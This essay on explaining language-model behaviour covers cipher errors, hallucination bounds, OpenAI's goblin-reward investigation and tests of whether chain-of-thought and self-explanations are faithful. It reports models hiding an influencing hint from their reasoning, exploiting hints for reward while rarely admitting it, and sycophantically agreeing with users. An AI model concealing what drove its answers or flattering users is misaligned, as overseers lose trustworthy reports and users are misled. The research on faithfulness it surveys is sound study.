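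Three possible laws concern the model itself. The training objective rewards the network for predicting the next token, which should favour probable text. How often a fact or task appears in the training data should affect how well the model learns it. Post-training should make whatever it rewards more common, including behaviour nobody meant to reward. Unlike the law about gases, all three are tendencies with exceptions, so they can support statistical explanations at best.

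### Errors that follow probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used language models' training objective to predict their behavior, then tested the predictions. They call this the teleological approach, because it explains a system by the problem that shaped it. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year and has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. Language models were shaped by the problem of predicting the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable text. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

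The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the Internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

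The table shows some of GPT-4's accuracy scores.

| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | the variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | the input | 21% | 11% |

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic and counting. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. Given 29 letters to count, it answered 30, a number much more common in text.

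The comparison of shifts is strong evidence because the obvious alternative would produce the opposite result. If the model moved each letter back one place at a time and sometimes slipped, a shift of 12 would be slightly easier than a shift of 13. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) reports signs of both slips and memorisation in models that reasoned step by step. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, which suggests slips, but rose sharply at 13, which suggests memorisation. Accuracy was also higher when the answer was more probable. All three patterns applied to the same outputs, so an explanation that cited only one would be incomplete.

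An investigator who had never seen the training text could reasonably infer from the rise in accuracy at 13 that this shift is common there. But like the inference from the shadow to the flagpole, this one runs from effect to cause, so the accuracy doesn't explain why the shift is common in the text.

The law also leaves much of each output unexplained. It explains why GPT-4 failed at a shift of 12, and perhaps why the wrong answer was a fluent English sentence, but not why that sentence was about the apocalypse.

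### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

GPT-4 is now old, and a regularity that held only for the models of 2023 would be closer to an accidental regularity than to a law. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study with an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy still varied with the probability of the answer, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

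The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared, but the tasks may have become too easy to show it. When the researchers made two of them harder, the effect returned. For example, o1 sorted words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. It also sometimes used more tokens on rare tasks. For instance, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

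Later reasoning models leave even less room for such effects in simple ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on writing better prompts, tested models on all 25 possible shifts with four prompting methods. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded about 98% correctly with three of the four, while the older GPT-4o scored between 74% and 85%. The fourth method often led o3-mini to give its answer in the wrong format. Accuracy of 98% means that rare shifts can't be much harder for o3-mini than common ones. The strongest models of 2026 would presumably do at least as well.

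More reasoning does not weaken every such pattern, though. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. Reasoning helped Claude more on the implausible sentences, which reduced its reliance on plausibility, but it helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on the plausible ones.

Model size also affects which tasks a model learns. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted examples of special tasks, such as comparing numbers, into a model's pre-training text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is better evidence of a law than a correlation in existing models. It also suggests why the pattern weakens in larger models, since a task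 that is too rare for a small model to learn may be common enough for a large one.

Counting remains difficult for some recent models. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked over 100 model variants to count repeated symbols in increasingly long lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a later version of the work, defines a model's limit as the greatest length at which it still gives the exact count most of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted perfectly up to a certain length, then suddenly gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when they were far from the true count. Across all the models, 500 was the most common wrong answer.

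This resembles GPT-4's answer of 30 for 29 letters, but Dai and Fan explain the failures differently. They argue that a model counts by moving through a limited series of internal states, much like counting on fingers, and guesses once it runs out of them. The two explanations are compatible. Running out of states would explain why the model stopped counting exactly, and the frequency of round numbers in text might explain why it then chose 500, though the second part is only a conjecture.

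### Why a model invents a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. They need not be lies, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes.

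Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a word it has rarely seen, because spelling has rules, but no rule connects a person with a birthday. If the training text never mentions the date, the model can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues estimate a bound on how often this will happen from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question the training text answers exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the net probably missed many more species. Likewise, a high singleton rate suggests that people will ask about many facts that the text never mentioned. The bound doesn't require the model to forget the facts it saw once, since it might remember all of those and still fail on the ones it never saw.

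Their theorem for such facts states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so for large N the bound can't be raised much.

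The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares the probability the model assigns to its relatively likely responses with the probability of those responses in the training text. Without this term, the theorem would be false, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. But such a model would predict ordinary text badly, and pre-training pushes δ towards zero. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar bound for a simpler setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

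This is close to what Hempel called a deductive-statistical explanation, since it derives a minimum rate of error from general assumptions. Those assumptions are idealised. For example, the derivation assumes that the training text contains no mistakes and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

The singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The answer can be worked out from the word, so it isn't an arbitrary fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model, and note that the model receives the word as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

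### Why guessing survives post-training

The bound applies to models that have only been pre-trained. Developers could then train a model to admit ignorance, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why models still guess. They attribute the guessing to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

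They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing a random birthday would lose about 9 points on average.

The survey of tests shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. The argument also assumes that developers train and select their models to do well on such tests, which seems likely, though this varies between companies.

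Together, the two arguments help explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date rather than "I don't know", but not why it gave 15 June rather than 3 July. The theorem treats every date as equally likely to be correct, so it can't distinguish one wrong date from another. Sampling explains some of the variation among the three dates that the same question produced. An investigator could compare the dates' logits to learn more. Perhaps 1 January scored highly because databases often use it as a placeholder, but that would need testing.

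Sometimes another regularity does explain the particular error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes cases in which the prompt points to one answer but the pre-training text favours another. Let k be a person or thing and t a type of question about it. The model's starting preference for the pair is then

π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k),

where π(k) is how often k appears in the text, relative to everything else, and π(t | k) is how often t comes up when k does. Suppose a prompt describes Michael Jordan the statistician and asks for his birthday. The basketball player appears in far more text, and people probably mention his birthday more often. If the model gives the player's birthday, frequency explains the date as well as the error.

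### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced a pattern to post-training. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using these creatures in metaphors. The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

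Many of the mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the others.

OpenAI took this uneven distribution as evidence against the idea that the model had picked up a general trend from the Internet, which should have spread more evenly across responses. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the idea, but a trend among technology enthusiasts might also appear mainly in Nerdy responses, because the instruction asks for that style. The distribution shows that the personality mattered, but it does not show whether the cause was the instruction or the training behind it.

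In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI next compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Because the compared outputs were for the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks both calling for goblins and earning high scores.

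That did not explain the goblins in responses without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI tracked responses with and without the instruction during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the rest. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy responses to the others. It may also have spread through data, because developers use some of a model's outputs as examples for further training. Some rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins became training examples, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI found many such mentions in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

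This loop complicates the comparison with the flagpole. Training data explain a model's outputs, but those outputs can become part of later training data and so help explain what the later data contain.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone, which suggests that the personality's instruction had been producing many of the mentions. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction also banned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

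The evidence for each step is good, though mostly correlational. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the reward, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. More fundamentally, the account doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI meant it to encourage playful language, but puns and exaggeration are playful too. Perhaps whatever produced the scores treated creatures as a sign of playfulness, or an early model already used them in its best answers. Without knowing why, OpenAI can remove this reward but can't easily predict which habit the next one will encourage.

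OpenAI's figures are consistent with two explanations of how the habit spread. Training might have made the model more likely to use a few particular words, or it might have changed the character the model plays, as the persona selection model would suggest.

### When a pattern only renames the output

Suppose a model calls a user's weak poem brilliant, and someone explains that the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear. If the only evidence of sycophancy is the praise for the poem, the explanation merely describes the output again. A medical student in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* makes the same mistake when he explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

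Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to judge such cases with a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They drew the list from several philosophical traditions and designed it for mechanistic explanations, which must trace a chain of causes. A bare regularity would not qualify as one, but most of the virtues apply to other explanations as well.

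An explanation is accurate if it fits the observations it was built on, and fruitful if it fits later ones. "The model is sycophantic" fits the model's praise of a user's poem because the speaker chose that explanation to fit it. To test whether it is fruitful, we could show the model the same poem and say that the user dislikes it. A sycophantic model should become more critical. If it still calls the poem brilliant, the praise may come from poor judgment of poetry rather than sycophancy.

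A good explanation should also be hard to vary. Suppose the model flatters poets but bluntly corrects their arithmetic. We could say that it is sycophantic only about poetry, and add another exception after the next surprise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log P(observations | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve this score. Each new exception improves the fit but adds complexity, so the score rises only if the exception accounts for enough of the observations.

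Another virtue, co-explanation, is the ability to account for several observations together. It equals

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) ) ]

for two observations x₁ and x₂. Say that, according to E, there is an even chance that the developer's reward favoured flattery. If it did, the model praises a weak poem 90% of the time and a weak business plan 90% of the time. If it did not, each figure is 10%. The chance of praise is then 50% for either one alone, but 41% for both, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. The explanation connects them through a common cause, which two separate labels such as "generous about poems" and "generous about plans" would not.

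"Because it is sycophantic" can therefore be a real explanation, if a weak one, when other outputs support it. It implies that the praise was part of a pattern and that the model would probably have praised a worse poem too. The explanation becomes stronger if someone finds what causes the tendency. CSET notes that changes to ChatGPT's post-training made it more sycophantic in April 2025, and that OpenAI withdrew the update. If the poet shared the poem with the updated version that month, the update would help explain why it praised the poem when the old version might not have.

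The word "hallucination" works the same way. Saying that a model invented a birthday because it hallucinated adds nothing. The account based on singleton rates is more informative because it predicts frequent errors about obscure people and few about Einstein, and it would be wrong if the errors were the other way round. The teleological account of GPT-4's errors does well on unification, since one idea covers ciphers, arithmetic and counting. The account of the goblins covers less but is more specific about the cause, and it would have failed if the Nerdy reward had scored outputs the same with or without creatures.

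Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that research on the insides of networks often lacks general principles. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. A catalogue of a model's quirks would have the same weakness. It might still be useful, because a user who knows that a model invents citations can check them, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the next model's quirks.

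### Combining patterns with contrasts

An explanation can combine Hempel's emphasis on what was to be expected with the search for a contrast. It uses the general pattern to establish what output to expect and the contrast to explain any departure from it.

Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of a little-known chemist and gets an invented date. She expected the right date or "I don't know", but models often invent dates for obscure people. Once she knows this, she may need no further explanation. Now suppose another user asks for Einstein's birthday and gets 14 April instead of 14 March. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, so this error doesn't fit the pattern, and it makes sense to look for what was different about the prompt. If the user had pasted in a web page with the wrong date, removing the page and asking again would test whether it caused the error.

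A pattern can predict an output correctly without being its cause. The chemist's wrong date might have come from a pasted web page too. The model would probably have given a wrong date without the page, as the singleton rate predicts, but in this case it would have copied the error from the page. The first user could check this as the second did, by running the prompt several times with and without the page. If the model gives the page's date in every run with the page and various dates without it, the page explains why she got that date.

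OpenAI's investigation combined the two methods at every stage. The later rate of goblins was surprising compared with the rate before GPT-5.1, and comparing versions led OpenAI to look for a change in training. The Nerdy responses stood out against the rate in other responses, and comparing outputs for the same task led OpenAI to the reward. A user who gets a single goblin in an answer about tax, with no Nerdy instruction, can learn from this why goblins had become more likely. To learn why one appeared in that answer rather than in the previous one, the user would have to rerun both prompts, and might find that the difference was due to random sampling.

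## The model's own account of its output

Asking a model why it produced an output is much easier than rerunning the prompt many times, and the model will nearly always give a fluent explanation. It is harder to tell whether that explanation is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that gradient-based checks are nearly impossible for many models because of their size and secrecy. Researchers therefore mostly test self-explanations from outside, by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

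### Reasons written before and after the answer

The reasons in a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model writes them first. The model writes a post-hoc explanation after the answer, usually because someone asked for one, so the explanation can't have influenced it. A post-hoc explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what influenced the answer.

The way a model writes a post-hoc explanation does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the output was produced. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, observes that asking a model to explain its output just runs the model again on a longer text. A model that explains why it wrote "biting" with a remark about dogs and postmen would probably make the same remark if the user had typed the word and attributed it to the model.

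In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues compared the parts of the input that mattered most to a model's answer with the parts its explanation emphasised. The two often differed. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar problem in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but this did not make them accurate accounts of the models' reasoning.

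A chain of thought can mislead by leaving something out. In the resampling experiments by Macar and colleagues, a hint biased many small choices in the reasoning without appearing in it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for reasons may also change the answer. The model is then explaining an answer it would not otherwise have given.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of a chain of thought plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

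1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a sentence attributing that answer to a professor.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the hint's influence.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased models by, for example, attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

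In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The hints included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in metadata. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and detailed account is no sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, then stopped helping. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

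Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged them 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9% of the time, so low rates are not inevitable in reasoning models. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion.

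A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns against searching for keywords because a model may mention a hint only when checking a finished answer, without having relied on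 the hint.

Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with what the hint says. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output. If adding any sentence made the model switch at random to one of the other three options, it would land on the hinted answer a third of the time, and a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint would be correct. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint.

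*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if the hint influences the reasoning and the reasoning then leads to the answer. The chain of thought is then incomplete, but its steps did influence the answer. It still omits what a reader would need to tell whether the model deferred to a professor.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

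The hint test can only detect when a model fails to mention a cause the researchers already know about. In a more demanding test, the model has to find a change to its input that would have altered its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) gives the example of a model that assesses a CV and then edits the CV to try to reverse its own recommendation. The researchers give the edited CV to the model in a new session and count the explanation as faithful if the recommendation changes.

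In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a problem about a box of sweets. Someone puts in 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. The model correctly answered 16, which is (2 × 3 + 2) × 2. The researchers then told it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, but the correct answer to that problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When they gave the model its revised problem in a new session, it answered 26. The revision was therefore wrong both as arithmetic and as a prediction of the model's own answer.

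This was typical. The table shows how often four models gave the target answer to their own revised problems, first in a new session and then with the earlier conversation still in the prompt.

| Model | New session | Earlier conversation included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 3% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |

The earlier conversation contains the target number, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. A user who checks a self-explanation with a follow-up question in the same chat could therefore get a false confirmation.

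The same four models did much better at changing the sentiment of film reviews, where 92% to 99% of their edits worked in a new session. But these edits changed 42% to 72% of the text on average, and an edit that large shows little about which words mattered. The mathematics results are hard to interpret because a model that fails may just be bad at working backwards from an answer.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by studying predictions made from a few simple facts. For example, a model might predict that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has heart disease, and his doctor might ask what would have led it to predict the opposite. Suppose the prediction changes when his blood pressure is lowered to 120. An answer of "80" would be true but not very informative, while "130" would be false and could lead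 the doctor to recommend a treatment that would not change the prediction.

The researchers first asked each model for a prediction on every possible combination of facts, up to 1,936 in a dataset. This showed exactly where its predictions changed. They could then measure how far a proposed edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's edit and x* is the nearest case with the opposite prediction. The distance d is the average change across the facts, each as a fraction of its full range.

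When asked for any change that would alter its prediction, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets. But its changes were larger than necessary, exceeding the smallest sufficient change by an average distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked to describe a house that it would value at over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible one, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

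When asked for the smallest such change, the seven models mostly changed too little. On the income dataset, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the smallest possible change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Unstable predictions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its unsuccessful edits failed under every wording. The researchers also saw no sign in the models' reasoning that the models tried to predict their own answers, and telling them to do so hardly helped. All seven models are now old, but the more capable ones did no better overall, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models are free of the problem.

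### Whether the explanations help people

A self-explanation may help someone predict a model's behavior even if it misses the exact point at which an answer changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with 28 volunteers and 50 of GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each question had seven follow-ups, and the volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer them, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer.

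Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 14 extra correct guesses out of 700. If the guesses were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. For human participants, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on the type of follow-up, despite the abstract's claim of consistent improvements. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it fits a warning in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident.

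The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. But explanations sometimes led volunteers to change a correct guess to a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Explanations seemed to help language models far more than they helped people. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the models being more willing to guess. Before seeing the explanations, the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of one type of yes/no follow-up question, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer. Post-hoc explanations helped slightly more than chains of thought.

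*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used language models as predictors. Explanations increased accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes (as an improvement from 70% to 80% would, for example). This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, though the human results suggest that people may not make good use of it.

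Nobody can predict the exact words of a longer output, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke each explanation into separate points and checked whether the model followed them on a new input (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*). For instance, GPT-4 Turbo explained its advice to a patient with a blocked nose by citing the need for diagnostic examinations, a bacterial test and a saline wash. Given a similar patient, it recommended only the saline wash, so it scored one in three.

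On average, student annotators found 81% to 89% of the relevant points in new summaries of news articles, but only 51% to 59% in new medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a general skill, such as summarising, better than decisions that depend on specific knowledge. Medical advice can also change greatly when a patient mentions one more fact, such as a new supplement.

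The scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because the main experiment had no comparison without them. Even without an explanation, anyone could guess that a news summary will include the main event. The medical scores are also less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo correctly broke only 57% of the explanations into points.

### Whether an explanation contains enough to fix the output

An explanation can help predict an output without fully accounting for it. Suppose the translation app's explanation for writing "tu" is that the tenant's letter was informal. If the app uses "vous" in half of all informal letters, something else must have contributed to the choice.

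Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. To test sufficiency, they have the model write new inputs that would fit the same explanation and answer them without seeing the explanation, then compare these answers with the original one. In the tenant's case, the model would write other informal letters and translate them. The explanation would be insufficient if many of the translations used "vous".

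The result depends on which inputs the test includes. If every informal letter in the test begins with "Hi", the explanation might pass, but it might fail if some begin with "Dear Mr Martin". Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the model doesn't give the same output for every input that fits the explanation. They let the model choose the inputs, expecting this to favour it because it would be interpreting its own words. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

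*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the individual reasons a model gives by asking it to name the three facts that mattered most to its decision. The researchers test whether each fact was necessary by removing it and checking whether the output changes. They test whether it was sufficient by keeping it and removing the other facts that they can change. The models' rankings partly agreed with the results, but the three facts they named were not reliably the strongest three by either measure.

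Testing both necessity and sufficiency helps when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as with the request and the note when the agent deleted a folder. The note would seem unimportant in a test of necessity, because the agent would have deleted the folder without it, but important in a test of sufficiency. If the agent cited the note, an investigator who only tested removing it would wrongly reject the explanation.

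### Training models to explain themselves better

Ordinary training rewards good answers and persuasive explanations, but not accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards such predictions directly. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence accurately. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading reasoning less likely. The reward does not discourage the model from following hints.

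In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with her and gave the minor nature of the offence as its reason. After training, it first reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still agreed with her, but its reasoning now showed that her opinion had determined the answer.

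A model could get credit for admitting influence by doing so every time, so Hase and Potts used a score that also penalises false admissions:

score = √( share of real influences detected × (1 − share of false alarms) ).

For gpt-oss-120b, this rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the second model detected 87% of real influences, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to new kinds of hint and, in a smaller model, to new subjects. Simply instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less.

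But the improvement from training did not carry over to hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied pairs of questions, such as one asking for the most of something and another for the least. Predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers had become more consistent, with no improvement in the reasoning. They saw no transfer between this training and the training with hints.

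CHIVE collects behaviours, tests their causes by editing prompts, and uses the results as broader training data. It trains models on two tasks. In one, the model reads a conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. In the other, it writes an open-ended explanation of the behaviour and proposes edits to test that explanation.

Training on the prediction task improved both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in every setting tested, including conversations from a new source and questions with hints, neither of which was part of the training. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

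Training on open-ended explanations had weaker results. In the hint test, only the larger model improved noticeably, from 0.59 to 0.68. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse. This is disappointing because an open-ended explanation could suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test, while the prediction task can only evaluate edits that someone has already proposed.

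The researchers also checked whether the improvement came from introspection, meaning information that only the model has about its own processing. If so, a model should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data does. But Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen predicted Llama no worse than Llama did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction in a hint test with the same two models, and the CHIVE researchers don't know why the results differ.

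### Whether these texts are explanations

Sarkar argues that a model's self-explanations are not explanations, and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe. He thinks users expect an explanation to draw on facts about how the model produced the output, such as its activations or training data. He argues that a model has no access to these facts when it writes its account, so the account can't reflect them.

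When a transformer continues a conversation, its attention layers can draw on the vectors at earlier positions, including those that helped to produce the answer. Some information about the original computation is therefore available when the model writes its explanation, so the claim about access is too strong. Experiments are needed to show whether a model uses this information, and the comparison between Qwen and Llama suggests that those models made little use of it.

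Sarkar's practical concern is more convincing. He describes two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received the answer that it was, and that they could find it in legal databases. This answer made them more confident, but it was not independent evidence because it came from the same model.

Sarkar still sees a use for a model's explanations of its output in helping people think critically about that output. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the network produced it. The model can explain the formula, and the user can check that explanation against the spreadsheet. Sarkar proposes that systems state that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against their answer.

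A model's explanations of its own output can provide some useful evidence. The experiments with predictors show that these explanations often contain information about what the model will do, even if another model could have worked it out from the same conversation. They can also suggest what to test. If the translation app tells the tenant that it wrote "tu" because of "Hi Paul", she can try changing that greeting first, though the evidence will come from rerunning the translation. An explanation is much less useful if an agent has already deleted a folder and nobody can recreate the original conditions. The log might confirm that the agent had read a note telling it to delete the folder, but not that the note made any difference.

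## What the words "belief" and "goal" claim about a model

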